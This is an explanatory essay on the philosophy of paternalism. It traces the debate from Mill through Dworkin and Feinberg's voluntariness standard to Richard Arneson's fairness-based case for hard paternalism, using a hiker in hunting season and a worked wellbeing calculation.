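# Hard paternalism and the voluntariness standard: Richard Arneson's welfarist case against Joel Feinberg

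## Mill's ban on paternalism and the positions that followed, 1859 to 1972

Paternalism is interference with a person against her will, for her own good. Suppose a woman wants to hike in the woods during hunting season in brown and green clothes that make her hard to see. She is an adult of sound mind. She knows that hunters are out and that they sometimes shoot people by mistake, but she would rather run the risk than wear a red jacket. A law requiring everyone in the woods to wear red would protect her against her will. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, discussed laws of this kind, and Richard Arneson used the example to argue against him in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005). They disagreed about whether the hiker's own safety could ever be a good reason to make her wear the jacket.

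### How each position treats the hiker

Hard antipaternalism, the strictest view, holds that nobody may override a competent adult's uncoerced choice for her own good if it wrongs no one else, however ill-informed or rash the choice is. On this view, a ranger may warn the hiker but may not stop her, even if she has never heard of hunting season. In her survey of the field, *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Jessica Begon finds few philosophers willing to accept this view.

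Most critics of paternalism hold a more moderate view, confusingly called soft paternalism. A soft paternalist thinks that interference for a person's own good is legitimate only when her choice is not, in Feinberg's phrase, "voluntary enough." How much voluntariness is enough depends on how bad and how likely the harm is. A soft paternalist ranger may hold the hiker at the trailhead while he finds out whether she knows about the hunters and whether she is drunk or overwhelmed by grief. Once he learns that she is sober, calm and informed, he must let her go in. Feinberg preferred to call this position soft antipaternalism because, on his account, it never overrides a choice that is really the person's own.

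A hard paternalist thinks that the danger to the hiker can justify stopping her even after the ranger has learned all this. Other considerations may still outweigh preventing harm to her. For example, the jacket might spoil something she cares about a great deal, or policing the woods might cost too much. Arneson, who defends hard paternalism, concludes that it can be acceptable and is sometimes required, but not that it is a generally desirable policy.

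Actual laws blur the three positions, because a clothing rule binds every hiker alike. A soft paternalist can support the rule for the sake of hikers who never gave the hunters a thought, and treat the burden on the informed hiker as a side effect. (Arneson later stipulated a version of the case with no thoughtless hikers in it.)

The word "soft" is ambiguous because people also use it for gentle means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes the best-known gentle means, the nudge, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge changes how a choice looks to people without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive, as when a cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level. Gentleness concerns how one interferes, whereas Feinberg's distinction concerns whose choices one may interfere with, so an intervention can easily be soft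 in one sense but not the other. The ranger who grabs an uninformed hiker by the arm uses force, yet soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense allows it. A park that stacks red jackets by the gate to influence hikers who already know the risk uses a gentle means, but on people whose choices are voluntary enough.

Some writers use the terms in a third way, calling interference "soft" if it helps people reach goals they already have and "hard" if it imposes new goals on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls these weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist will restrain a man who jumps from a window believing he will float, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. From here on, this report uses "soft" and "hard" only in Feinberg's sense.

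Welfarism, as used here, is the view that a policy should be judged by how well people's lives go as a result and how that wellbeing is distributed among them. The simplest version is utilitarianism, which favours the policy with the largest total wellbeing, no matter who gets it. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient would otherwise be. Suppose a clothing rule reduces a prudent and fortunate hiker's wellbeing by as much as it increases a reckless and unlucky one's. A utilitarian would be indifferent to the rule, but a prioritarian would favour it because the hiker who gains would otherwise be worse off. Arneson later based an argument for hard paternalism on this difference, but the older dispute was argued in utilitarian terms.

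### Mill's principle and the unsafe bridge

The modern debate starts with the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he set out to defend "one very simple principle", that society may compel or control a person only to prevent harm to others. Gerald Dworkin pointed out in *Paternalism* (1972) that this is two principles. The first, which hardly anybody disputes, is that preventing harm to others can justify compulsion. The second, the ban on paternalism, is that a person's own good never justifies it.

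Mill's ban protects only adults, and it rules out force and punishment, including punishment by public opinion. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill insists that he is not recommending indifference. People owe each other help in telling better from worse, and they may press their advice on someone who has not asked for it. But they may not tell an adult that he shall not "do with his life for his own benefit what he chooses".

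Mill's most famous example, in the chapter on applications, is a man who starts across a bridge known to be unsafe when there is no time to warn him. An officer, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires", and the man does not want to end up in the water. Later retellings often omit Mill's qualification that when harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

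*On Liberty* applies the same reasoning to the sale of poisons. The state may require sellers to label a bottle as poison, since no buyer can wish not to know what is in it. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would go too far, because it would make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

Readers disagree about whether Mill was a soft paternalist. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* reads him as opposing interference with fully voluntary choices but favouring some interference with impaired ones, which is close to Feinberg's position. Arneson's early paper *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) reads Mill's ban as absolute and Feinberg's view as a severe hedging of it. Begon notes that Arneson defended hard antipaternalism at the time but has since changed his mind. Part of the disagreement over Mill is verbal, because if seizing the man at the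 bridge does not infringe his liberty, as Mill thought, it is no exception to the ban. But Mill would also stop children and people who are delirious or overexcited from running a mere risk, which is hard to reconcile with hard antipaternalism and looks like a first sketch of a voluntariness test.

### The utilitarian case for a ban

Mill was a utilitarian, so he owed his readers an argument that a ban makes people's lives go better. Dworkin sets the argument out in five steps, which go roughly like this:

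1. Restraint is an evil, so anyone who proposes it has to justify it.
2. The conduct at issue affects only the person herself, so protecting others cannot supply the justification.
3. That leaves her own good as the only candidate.
4. But compulsion either cannot advance her good or brings evils that outweigh whatever good it does.
5. So her own good is never enough to justify compulsion.

The argument depends on the fourth step, and Mill gives several grounds for it. Each person cares more about her own wellbeing than anyone else does, close friends and family aside, and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Officials who overrule her have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which they may misapply to her even when they are true. Compulsion also provokes spirited people into doing the opposite. The ground Mill calls the strongest concerns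 majorities. Members of the public judge their own interests when they make rules about harm to others, but when they make rules about what people do to themselves, they are at best guessing at what is good for somebody else, and often only enforcing their own tastes. Mill concludes that when the public does interfere, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

Mill also presented the opposing case well. His imagined opponent argues that society protects children from themselves, and that some adults are plainly no better than children at running their lives. The opponent adds that a ban on gambling or drunkenness need not stifle any interesting experiment in living, because these things have been "tried and condemned from the beginning of the world until now". Mill replies partly that society has power over each person throughout childhood, so it has itself to blame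 if it lets many people grow up unable to act on distant consequences. This is a weak reply, because even if society is at fault for a bad chooser's condition, a restriction might still do her good.

The larger difficulty is that a utilitarian can support the ban only if it produces the most good, and whether it does is an empirical question. Christian Coons and Michael Weber's *Introduction* to the collection *Paternalism: Theory and Practice* (2013) points out that nothing rules out a paternalistic act that maximises utility. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, an early critic of Mill, complained that nobody had proved that most adults know their own interests so well that compulsion could never help them. A century later the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart remarked that Mill's normal person has "the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed".

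A utilitarian can plausibly reply that some paternalistic acts might do more good than harm, but legislators cannot reliably tell which ones, so a flat ban is better than letting them try. This would make the ban a strategy, which is how Arneson describes Mill's version. The strategy is sound only if this pessimism about legislators is justified. Anyone who could identify a class of cases where interference clearly helps, and keep officials within that class, would have a utilitarian reason to make an exception. Coons and Weber add that the reply seems to miss what people dislike about paternalism. If opponents objected only because it backfires, they should be hoping for a breakthrough in psychology that would make it work, and they plainly aren't.

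### Dworkin's essay of 1972

Arneson wrote in 1980 that philosophers had until recently tended to dismiss Mill's ban on paternalism, and that Dworkin and Feinberg were prominent among those who re-examined it carefully. Dworkin noticed that Mill was far less strict about lying, keeping faith and government intervention in the economy, where he laid down a general rule and then allowed exceptions. Mill even granted that people are poor judges of some things that would improve them, and of irrevocable decisions about their distant future. This raises the question of why he made the ban on paternalism absolute when he accepted a presumption in these other cases.

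Dworkin answers that Mill had a second argument, which does not depend on consequences. Mill wrote that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself. On this argument, coercing an adult for his own good denies that he is an independent person, however wise or unwise his choice. Feinberg later developed this second argument, while Arneson returned to the first.

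Dworkin thought that even the second argument does not support a complete ban, and he cited an exception that Mill himself made. Mill held that the law should refuse to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because he gives up all future use of the liberty that was the reason for leaving him alone. Dworkin drew from this the narrow principle that paternalism can be legitimate when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person restricted. He then asked whether consent could justify paternalism in more cases.

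The model is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore whatever he says when he hears the Sirens. The crew may keep him tied because he asked them to. Citizens have made no such request about seat belts. But they all know that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or irrational, and Dworkin suggested that it would be prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" against themselves. Legislators should then ask which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance. He proposed several kinds:

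- Measures that secure goods such as health, which people need whatever else they want. This is the usual argument for compulsory schooling.
- Protection against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, such as taking drugs that addict people or destroy their minds.
- Delay for decisions that people usually make under extreme pressure. Rational people would not accept an absolute prohibition of suicide, Dworkin thought, but they would accept an enforced waiting period. He imagined a board that had to talk with the person and had no power to refuse.
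- Restrictions on risks that people know about but do not take seriously enough. A smoker who has never heard the facts needs only information. One who knows them but discounts a danger because it is decades away might be a fit subject for compulsion.

Dworkin's hardest case is a driver who knows the accident statistics and says that the bother of fastening a seat belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin was inclined to call this weighing irrational, assuming that the man is otherwise like the rest of us and has no taste for danger. He thought that after a bad crash the man would admit that the bother had not been so great. Dworkin admitted that he neglected his own belt too, but he agreed with everybody else's calculation and failed to act on it. He granted that the case for compelling a driver like himself is much stronger, since it would not impose a good that the driver rejects. People are more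 reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values.

Dworkin also set limits on paternalism. He thought people should be free to take some great risks. Requiring a seat belt barely interferes with driving, but banning mountaineering might take away something central to a climber's life. He placed a heavy burden of proof on the authorities to show the harm and its probability: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." He also held that the state must use a means that doesn't restrict liberty if one would achieve the same end, even at great expense.

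Dworkin himself saw the weakness in his test, which is that a dispute about what rational people would agree to may really be a dispute about values. The hiker's case can easily become one. If her brown and green clothes are like the driver's unfastened belt, a trivial convenience set against a serious risk of death, then rational people would presumably accept the red jacket in advance. If going unseen through the woods matters to her the way a summit matters to a climber, they might not. Dworkin's test produces no answer until somebody decides which comparison is right, and the hiker's own view may not settle it.

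## Feinberg's voluntariness standard, 1971 to 1986

Feinberg wanted to avoid two extremes. One would let the state protect people from themselves whenever it knows better, so it could ban whiskey, cigarettes and fried food. The other would never allow such protection, which would mean abandoning much familiar law, including the rules that a victim's consent is no defense to killing, that courts won't enforce a contract to become a slave, and that patients need a prescription for many drugs. Feinberg first attempted a middle course in "Legal Paternalism" (1971), which he reprinted in *Social Philosophy*. The essay proposed what he called "the standard of voluntariness".

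### The test in the 1971 essay

The essay separates two questions about a dangerous choice. One is whether the risk is reasonable. Feinberg borrowed a list of considerations from a 1915 article on the law of negligence:

- how likely the harm is
- how serious it would be
- how likely the person is to get what she is taking the risk for
- how much that goal is worth to her
- whether a safer route to the same goal exists

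Driving sixty miles an hour through a twenty-mile-an-hour zone to reach a party on time is unreasonable, but driving fifty to get a pregnant woman to the maternity ward may be reasonable. Outsiders have the most trouble judging what the goal is worth, because that depends on the person's own preferences. A heart patient who keeps working hard, knowing it could kill him, may be quite reasonable if the work matters enough to him.

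The other question is whether the choice is voluntary. A person takes a risk fully voluntarily when she knows all the relevant facts and acts without compulsion. Misinformation, neurotic compulsion, excitement, alcohol and immature reasoning each make a choice less voluntary, so voluntariness comes in degrees. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his scrambled eggs because he thinks it is salt is near the bottom of the scale, while most harmful choices fall somewhere in the middle.

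Feinberg argues that the state may prevent self-harming conduct only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when officials need to step in briefly to find out whether it is. He reasons that a choice produced by ignorance or derangement is as alien to the person as somebody else's choice. The choice must also be dangerous, so there is no reason to stop a drunk from walking home along a safe street, even though he isn't acting very voluntarily.

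Officials cannot observe voluntariness directly, so Feinberg lets them presume that some choices are not voluntary. A policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe may use force, because hardly anyone would do such a thing voluntarily. The man can then go before a tribunal, which may consider only "whether the choice really is his", not whether it is wise. If the evidence shows that he is calm, competent and free, and he still wants to do it, the tribunal has to let him. The stronger the presumption against him, the more elaborate the procedure and the stricter the standard of evidence.

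Feinberg applied the test to a patient, Mr. Roe, who wants a drug that his doctor refuses to prescribe because it will harm him. Suppose Roe insists that the drug is harmless. The state will side with the doctor on a medical question. It may then stop Roe from taking the drug, because he believes it is harmless and so isn't choosing to take something harmful.

Now suppose that Roe accepts the medical facts and says he wants to harm himself. The wish is so odd that it raises a presumption against him. But if nobody can find any sign of illness, severe depression or the like, and he convinces an objective panel, the state must leave him alone.

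Feinberg was most troubled by a third version, in which Roe says the pleasure is worth the risk. Roe may be a convinced hedonist who prefers a short, intense life, and Feinberg thought that a state with the power to declare such a philosophy "sick" would inevitably misuse that power. Whether the choice seems voluntary therefore depends on the drug. If it gives an hour of mild euphoria and then a violently painful death, the choice is unreasonable enough to suggest that something is wrong with the chooser. If it resembles tobacco, which does its damage over decades, the risk may still be unreasonable, but that is weak evidence that the choice isn't voluntary, because plenty of normal people take the same risk.

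The case of the Roe who wants to harm himself shows a weakness in the voluntariness standard. Feinberg remarks in passing that Roe's convincing the panel would be an "unlikely event". If panels treat the strangeness of a wish as proof that it is not voluntary, the standard will forbid much of what a hard paternalist would forbid, though for a different stated reason. It is a real alternative to hard paternalism only if panels look for signs of impairment other than the wish itself, and stop interfering when they find none.

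### Arneson's objection in 1980

Arneson first criticised the standard for allowing too much interference. His *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's 1971 conclusion and argues that Mill's absolute ban on paternalism, on its best interpretation, can survive the then-recent objections and is more appealing than any alternative Feinberg or Dworkin had proposed.

*Mill versus Paternalism* distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make one's own self-regarding choices and take responsibility for the results. Forcing someone to keep her options open may give her more freedom later on, which was Dworkin's reason for refusing to enforce slavery contracts, but it still takes the decision away from her. The article argues against Feinberg that impulsive and even irrational acts can express a person's settled character. A strict test that protects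 only calm, deliberate choices is therefore a test of rationality rather than voluntariness.

Arneson gave a good illustration in 2005, when he no longer held the view. A man decides on impulse to race his car along a windy, foggy road. (Suppose the road is otherwise empty.) He may be acting entirely in character, and he may like being someone who decides things this way, even if it turns out badly. He has never thought carefully about this, and he would be indignant to hear that the decision was not his own. Whether or not he should be allowed to drive, it seems false that his choice is as foreign to him as a stranger's would be.

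This objection is strong against some of the things that reduce voluntariness and weak against others. Impulsiveness can be part of who someone is, so the racing driver example is a reason for Feinberg to put less weight on lack of deliberation, perhaps counting it only when it is out of character. A mistake about what is in the salt shaker can't be part of who someone is, at least not in the same way, and the man about to eat eggs with arsenic on them has no complaint if somebody knocks the fork out of his hand. The racing driver example is no reason to leave him alone, as hard antipaternalism would. Arneson later admitted that he had defended something close to hard antipaternalism "not very consistently or successfully".

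In the article, Arneson also made a point about defining paternalism that Feinberg found helpful in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson imagined a society in which everybody would most like never to be challenged to a duel, but would rather fight than lose honour once challenged. A ban on duelling gives these people what they want, so it isn't paternalistic. Feinberg agreed, but the two differed over cases where a few people would like to keep duelling. Under Arneson's definition, the ban is paternalistic towards those few because it restricts them against their will for their own good. Feinberg preferred to ask what the rule as a whole is for. If its purpose is to give most people the security they want, the burden on the rest is a by-product.

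That argument lets Feinberg accept many sensible laws, including food safety rules that stop a few shoppers from buying impure food at a discount. It could also make almost any popular restriction seem non-paternalistic, since a majority will usually be glad of it. Feinberg thought that if the state could easily satisfy both the majority and the minority at tolerable cost but fails to, it is more plausible to suspect the state of forcing prudence on the minority.

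### The factors and the sliding scale in *Harm to Self*

*Harm to Self* is the third volume of Feinberg's four-volume work *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. He recast the 1971 essay entirely for it, though several of the old paragraphs survive. As Arneson summarises the mature theory, a choice can fall short of full voluntariness in several ways. The hiker who leaves her red jacket behind in hunting season can illustrate each of them:

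- She chooses under coercion or duress. Her brother has threatened to throw her out of the house if she wears the jacket.
- She has made a factual mistake that matters to the decision, for instance about the date on which the season ends.
- She is in an emotional state that makes it hard to think clearly, because her partner left her that morning.
- She reasons badly. A hunter shot someone last week, and she concludes that another accident can't be due for months.
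- She has not considered the matter with any care.

Feinberg combines all of these into a single scale. A choice at the top is supposed to reflect the person's stable values, attitudes and desires faithfully. Few real choices are perfectly voluntary, so a state that protected only those could supervise nearly everything people do. Feinberg therefore requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough", a standard that rises with the harm at stake and how hard it would be to undo.

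Suppose the hiker reaches the trailhead after a quarrel and two beers. She knows that rain is forecast and that hunters are out. She decides to leave her raincoat and her red jacket in the car.

The hiker who sets out without a raincoat is an easy case. At worst she will get soaked, turn back and be dry by evening. Because so little is at stake, her choice needs only a low degree of voluntariness, and it meets that standard even though she is neither calm nor quite sober. The ranger may warn her about the rain, but he must let her go.

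The jacket is different because without it she might be shot and killed, which is unlikely but irreversible. Her state of mind is the same as when she left the raincoat, but the test is now stricter, and she may well fail it. If she does, the ranger may keep her at the trailhead, but only until she is sober and over the quarrel. In Feinberg's parallel two-party case, a man who is drunk and ill-informed agrees to somebody's dangerous proposal. The law may delay the arrangement, but if he agrees again the next day, sober and knowing the facts, it has no further ground to interfere.

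The same state of mind can be good enough for refusing the raincoat but not for refusing the red jacket, for two reasons. The first, which carries over from the 1971 essay, is that the more harmful a choice is, the more likely it is that something has gone wrong with the chooser. Sober, calm people often leave raincoats behind, but very few would risk being shot to avoid wearing red. The second is that it matters more to catch a choice that isn't really hers when she could die than when she could only get wet. Later defenders of the scale developed this second reason into an argument about the consequences of errors.

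The first reason, by itself, shows only that the ranger should want better evidence that the hiker is sober before he lets her go without the jacket, not that she has to be more sober. To require greater sobriety, Feinberg has to rely on something like the second reason, which brings concern for the hiker's welfare into a test that was meant only to establish whose choice it is.

Feinberg can reply that the danger only determines how voluntary the choice has to be. Once the choice is that voluntary, the danger gives no further reason to interfere. This keeps his position soft, provided that for every harm, however terrible, some attainable degree of voluntariness is enough. If the standard for a grave harm were so high that no real person could meet it, the scale would amount to a prohibition.

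### Foolish choices and the young smoker

A choice can be voluntary enough and still be unreasonable, because voluntariness depends on how a person came to choose, not on how well she weighed the gains against the losses. Someone who is calm, free and fully informed can still put an absurdly high value on looking stylish. If the standard required reasonable choices, officials would have to decide what her goals are worth, which is the item on the 1971 list that they are worst placed to judge.

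Feinberg applied the voluntariness standard to smokers. The state may keep the medical facts in front of them constantly, "with no softening of the gory details", so that nobody smokes in ignorance. If the state banned smoking outright once they knew the facts, it would be telling them that it is a better judge than they are of what is worthwhile in their own lives. He thought such a policy had "an acrid moral flavor" and risked tyranny.

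Some of those smokers will later wish that the state had stopped them. Arneson describes young adults who take up cigarettes because smoking fits their self-image, though they know that older people tend to regret having started and care more about health and less about style. On Feinberg's standard, their future regret is no reason to interfere, because what matters is how voluntary the choice is when they make it. A young woman has the same authority to decline to save for her old age, or to sign for a loan that she will one day think was stupid, and the loan contract still binds her at fifty.

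Regret can matter indirectly, as evidence that the original choice rested on a factual mistake. If older smokers regret smoking because they discovered something they did not know at nineteen, such as how hard it is to quit, a soft paternalist may step in. Arneson's example excludes this, since his young smokers know what is coming and care about different things than their older selves do. Gratitude and resentment work much the same way. The Victorian Web observes that if the man seized at the unsafe bridge resents it, his rescuer must not stop him again, but was still right to stop him the first time, as long as the rescuer did not know how he would react.

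Addiction complicates the smoker's case. According to the Victorian Web, the decision to start taking a severely addictive drug may be free, while the later "choices" to continue are impaired. If that holds for nicotine, the standard protects a nineteen-year-old's choice to light her first cigarette more firmly than a fifty-year-old smoker's choice to light her next one. The state would then have a better case for intervening after much of the damage was done. Feinberg's theory has no obvious way to avoid this result, because it judges each choice by how voluntary it is at the time.

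### Personal sovereignty

Mill's main reason for leaving the young smokers alone was that interference usually goes wrong. Feinberg thought that they needed firmer protection. He distinguished four ways of relating a person's right to run her own life to her good:

1. The right is a means to the good. People should decide for themselves because their lives usually go better that way.
2. The two never conflict, because interference always does a person more harm than her own folly would.
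3. The right is as basic as the good, and it prevails when they conflict.
4. Both are basic, and one has to weigh them against each other case by case.

Feinberg placed Mill mostly in the first position. He wrote that Mill fooled both his critics and himself into thinking he opposed paternalism without exception, because he argued so well for the usefulness of self-government. Mill's refusal to enforce slavery contracts showed that he did allow exceptions, since it put the person's good above his choice when the two clearly conflicted. The claim that they never conflict would have justified the absolute ban Mill wanted, but he could not prove it. And if the right to self-government is weighed against the person's good, as in the fourth position, the paternalist has a reason that will sometimes outweigh the right.

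Feinberg took the third position and called the right personal sovereignty. Even if a man risks his life rashly, it is his life, so the decision must be his, "for better or worse". Feinberg modelled the right on national sovereignty. One foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty just as a squadron of fighters over the capital does, although the fighters are far more serious. Personal sovereignty is also all or nothing, so nobody who accepts it can defend a seat belt law by arguing that the infringement is tiny and the gain in safety is large. Arneson later attacked this absoluteness.

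The boundaries of the domain are much less clear than the strength of the right within it. Feinberg included a person's body, some space around it, her property, and the decisions that shape a life, such as which career to follow, whom to marry and whether to have children. Control of the body includes the right to choose surgery as well as refuse it, so a woman who wants to be sterilized and finds a willing surgeon is within her rights. As a general guide, Feinberg included decisions that primarily and directly affect only the person who makes them.

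Feinberg's example is a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and rises fresh for a hard day's work. His drinking saddens his friends and sets a bad example, and he contributes less to the economy than he otherwise might. Feinberg thought these effects were too indirect to make the drinking anybody else's business, though he admitted that some cases are borderline.

Feinberg's right to sovereignty is absolute, but he left open whether it covers a choice like the hiker's jacket. He mentions wearing a red or a green shirt while hunting as one of the minor choices it might not cover. He advised liberals who want to allow seat belt laws to limit the domain of sovereignty to critical decisions, rather than say that small invasions of it are acceptable. If the domain is limited in this way, a rule requiring red clothing does not infringe the hiker's sovereignty at all, but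 if it also includes minor choices, the rule infringes her sovereignty completely and needs some justification besides her own safety.

Sovereignty supplies an objection even to interference that works, which Coons and Weber found missing from the utilitarian case for a ban. But it may not be an argument against hard paternalism. Arneson points out that sovereignty already includes the claim that nobody may override a competent adult's voluntary choice for her own good, so accepting sovereignty is hardly a reason to accept that claim. Readers who doubt the claim are likely to doubt sovereignty too.

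### What the ban covers

Feinberg's stated conclusion is narrower than his language about sovereignty suggests. He denies that preventing harm to the actor herself is any reason to criminalize her conduct when her choice is voluntary enough, but he does not deny that a prohibition might have other support. Suicides and reckless accidents cost the public money, for example. Feinberg thought such costs were often too slight to justify a ban in an ordinary modern society, but that in a besieged garrison that needs every defender, nobody could claim that killing himself was a private matter.

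The ban extends to laws that punish one person to protect another from her own decision. For example, a borrower who badly needs capital may be willing to pay fifty per cent interest. A usury law punishes only the lender, but Feinberg counts it as paternalistic towards the borrower because it blocks her plan on the ground that the state knows better what is good for her.

Even when a choice is not voluntary enough, Feinberg thinks the state should never threaten the chooser with punishment. It can instead detain her temporarily, void her contract or commit her to a hospital. Arneson summarizes this view less precisely, as holding that nonvoluntary self-harm is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. His summary fits laws against people who exploit someone's confusion better than laws against the confused person.

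The ban does not cover taxation. Feinberg had already suggested in 1971 that the state might tax smoking to make it less attractive, and Arneson reports that the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* explicitly accepts discouraging self-harm as a paternalistic reason for shaping tax policy. Feinberg treated taxes differently because a criminal conviction brings official condemnation and usually a serious penalty, which makes it both more coercive than a tax and a different kind of coercion.

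This concession is hard to reconcile with sovereignty. A cigarette tax applies even to a smoker whose choice is perfectly voluntary, and it is partly meant to steer him away from that choice for his own good. A high enough tax will force him to quit as effectively as a ban would. If a single fishing boat violates a nation's sovereignty, one would expect a tax with this purpose to violate a smoker's. Arneson was unsure whether Feinberg meant to assert the broad right or only the rule about criminal law. He also could not find a commitment either way on how private people should treat each other, such as whether someone may exaggerate the dangers of smoking to keep a friend from taking it up.

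## Arneson's argument from utility and fairness, from 1989

In 1980 Arneson complained that Feinberg's standard let the state interfere too much. By 1989 he had changed sides and objected that a ban on paternalism is unfair. He asked which people do better and which do worse when nobody overrules them, whereas Mill had argued about people in general.

Arneson made the argument in "Paternalism, Utility, and Fairness", published in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* in 1989 and reprinted by Dworkin in a 1997 collection of essays on *On Liberty*. In *Description of Research*, an overview of his own work, Arneson describes the article as arguing that strict antipaternalism is unfair to bad choosers. The philosopher Kristin Voigt quotes and discusses the 1989 article's central passages in *Paternalism and equality*. Arneson restated the argument in his 2005 article on Feinberg, changing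 one premise.

### The argument step by step

Taken together, the two versions go roughly like this:

1. People differ widely in how well they work out what would be good for them and act on it.
2. They owe much of this difference to genes and upbringing, which they did not choose.
3. If the law leaves harmful options open, good choosers will mostly avoid them, and bad choosers will take them more often.
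4. Bad choosers therefore tend to have worse lives overall.
5. It is unfair when people have worse lives through no fault of their own (the 1989 version), or benefits to the worse off count for more, as prioritarians hold (the 2005 version).
6. So a ban on paternalism favours people who are already better off at the expense of people who are worse off, and this counts against the ban.

The first premise covers more than intelligence. In the passage that Voigt quotes from 1989, Arneson mentions both deliberating about plans and carrying them out skilfully. In 2005 he added the disposition to use one's ability when it matters, since someone may be able to read a loan agreement but never bother. His terms "good chooser" and "bad chooser" are shorthand for a difference of degree, and they hide some variation within each person, because many people are careful with money but not with drink.

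The third premise is about what happens when the law removes an option. A perfectly prudent person picks the best option from any set, so she gains nothing when a bad one is removed, except perhaps the time she would have spent ruling it out. Someone who would have taken the bad option gains a good deal. A ban on removing options for people's own good therefore preserves a freedom that the prudent can use well but that lets the imprudent hurt themselves. Arneson wrote in 1989 that such a ban "gives to the haves and takes from the have-nots". In 2005 he called antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers".

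Feinberg can answer part of this. His soft paternalism already stops people who are drunk, misinformed or distraught, and bad choosers are presumably in these states more often than good choosers. Arneson grants that soft paternalism would prevent some of their mistakes. But Feinberg himself held that a choice can be voluntary enough and still be unreasonable. Some choices will pass any threshold he sets, and those made by bad choosers will tend to turn out worse than those made by good choosers. A higher threshold would shrink this gap, but to close it Feinberg would have to require good judgment, and then his standard would no longer be a test of voluntariness.

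Arneson claims only that the fourth premise holds on average. An heir can choose badly all his life and still live in comfort, while a careful woman on low wages may never get far ahead. A restriction aimed at bad choosers can burden her too. For example, a usury law that forbids loans at fifty per cent interest treats a foolish borrower the same as one who has correctly calculated that such a loan is the best of her poor options.

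Arneson changed the fifth premise. Equality and priority usually favour the same policies, but they differ over a restriction that makes good choosers worse off and helps nobody. Such a restriction narrows the gap between the two groups, so someone who values equality for its own sake has to count that in its favour, even if she thinks the losses outweigh it. A prioritarian sees nothing good in it, because nobody benefits. The 2005 version is better because it supports a restriction only when bad choosers gain something.

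Both versions of Arneson's argument are compatible with Mill's claim that most adults know their own interests better than any official could, because bad choosers might be a minority who would gain a lot from losing a particular option. But Arneson does need officials to recognise such options fairly reliably, so Mill's pessimism about legislators still threatens the argument.

### A worked example

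Suppose a society has 100 people. Eighty are good choosers with a lifetime wellbeing of 90, and twenty are bad choosers with a lifetime wellbeing of 40. The state is considering a ban on some option. The ban would lower each good chooser's wellbeing by 1, perhaps through inconvenience and taxes for enforcement, and raise each bad chooser's by 3.

Under the ban, the good choosers lose 80 in total and the bad choosers gain 60, so total wellbeing falls from 8,000 to 7,980. On these figures, Mill was right that interference does more harm than good, and a utilitarian would oppose the ban.

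A prioritarian gives more weight to the bad choosers' gains. One simple way to do this is to take the square root of each person's wellbeing before adding. Square roots grow more and more slowly, so an extra point counts for less the higher a person already stands. At 40 it counts about one and a half times as much as it does at 90. The bad choosers' 60 points are then worth nearly 90 of the good choosers' points, which is more than the 80 that the good choosers lose. The sum of square roots rises by about 0.43, and a prioritarian who uses this measure would support the ban. (Only the direction of the change matters here, because the size of a change in square roots has no everyday meaning.)

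Small changes to the facts reverse the result:

| Version of the example | Change in total wellbeing | Change in sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Bad choosers start at 40 and gain 3 | −20 | +0.43 |
| Bad choosers start at 50 and gain 3 | −20 | −0.05 |
| Bad choosers start at 40 and gain 2 | −40 | −1.10 |
| Bad choosers start at 40 and gain 3, but 20 of the 80 good choosers also start at 40 | −20 | −0.10 |

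In the second row, the bad choosers are still much worse off than the good choosers, but the gap is no longer large enough to justify the ban. In the third, the ban works less well than its supporters hoped. The last row adds people like the careful woman on low wages. They gain nothing from the ban, and because they are badly off, their losses count for more.

The verdict on the ban depends on the weights as well as the facts. Suppose everyone's wellbeing is the same as in the second row, where the bad choosers start at 50, but the prioritarian uses logarithms, which favour the worse off more strongly than square roots do. The sum of logarithms rises by about 0.27, so the ban now looks like an improvement. Two people could therefore agree on every effect of the law and on the principle that the worse off have priority, and still disagree about the law because they differ on how much priority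 to give.

Arneson says that hard paternalism becomes more attractive the more strongly one favours the worse off. The example bears this out. With the original figures, a utilitarian will support the ban only if each bad chooser gains more than 4, whereas a gain of about 2.7 is enough with square roots. Priority for the worse off reduces the gain needed to justify a restriction, but only evidence about the particular restriction can show whether the gain is large enough. If the bad choosers gained 5 each, utility would justify the ban without the argument from fairness.

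### What counts as a worse life

The numbers also depend on some account of what makes a life go well, and Arneson changed his. In another article of 1989, "Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare", he took a person's welfare to be the satisfaction of the preferences she would have about her own life if she thought them through calmly, with full information and no mistakes in reasoning. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) traces how he gave this view up from the late 1990s and came to hold that some things make a person's life better whether or not she values them. In his example, Samantha writes an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she has absorbed a silly theory of art. Arneson held that the poem still makes her life go better.

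This change enlarges the class of bad choosers. Suppose the young woman who smokes because she cares more about style than about a long life would still have that preference after ideal reflection. She is choosing well by Arneson's 1989 standard but may be choosing badly by his later one. Disputes about whether smokers are bad choosers could then easily turn into disputes about values, the difficulty Dworkin found in his own test.

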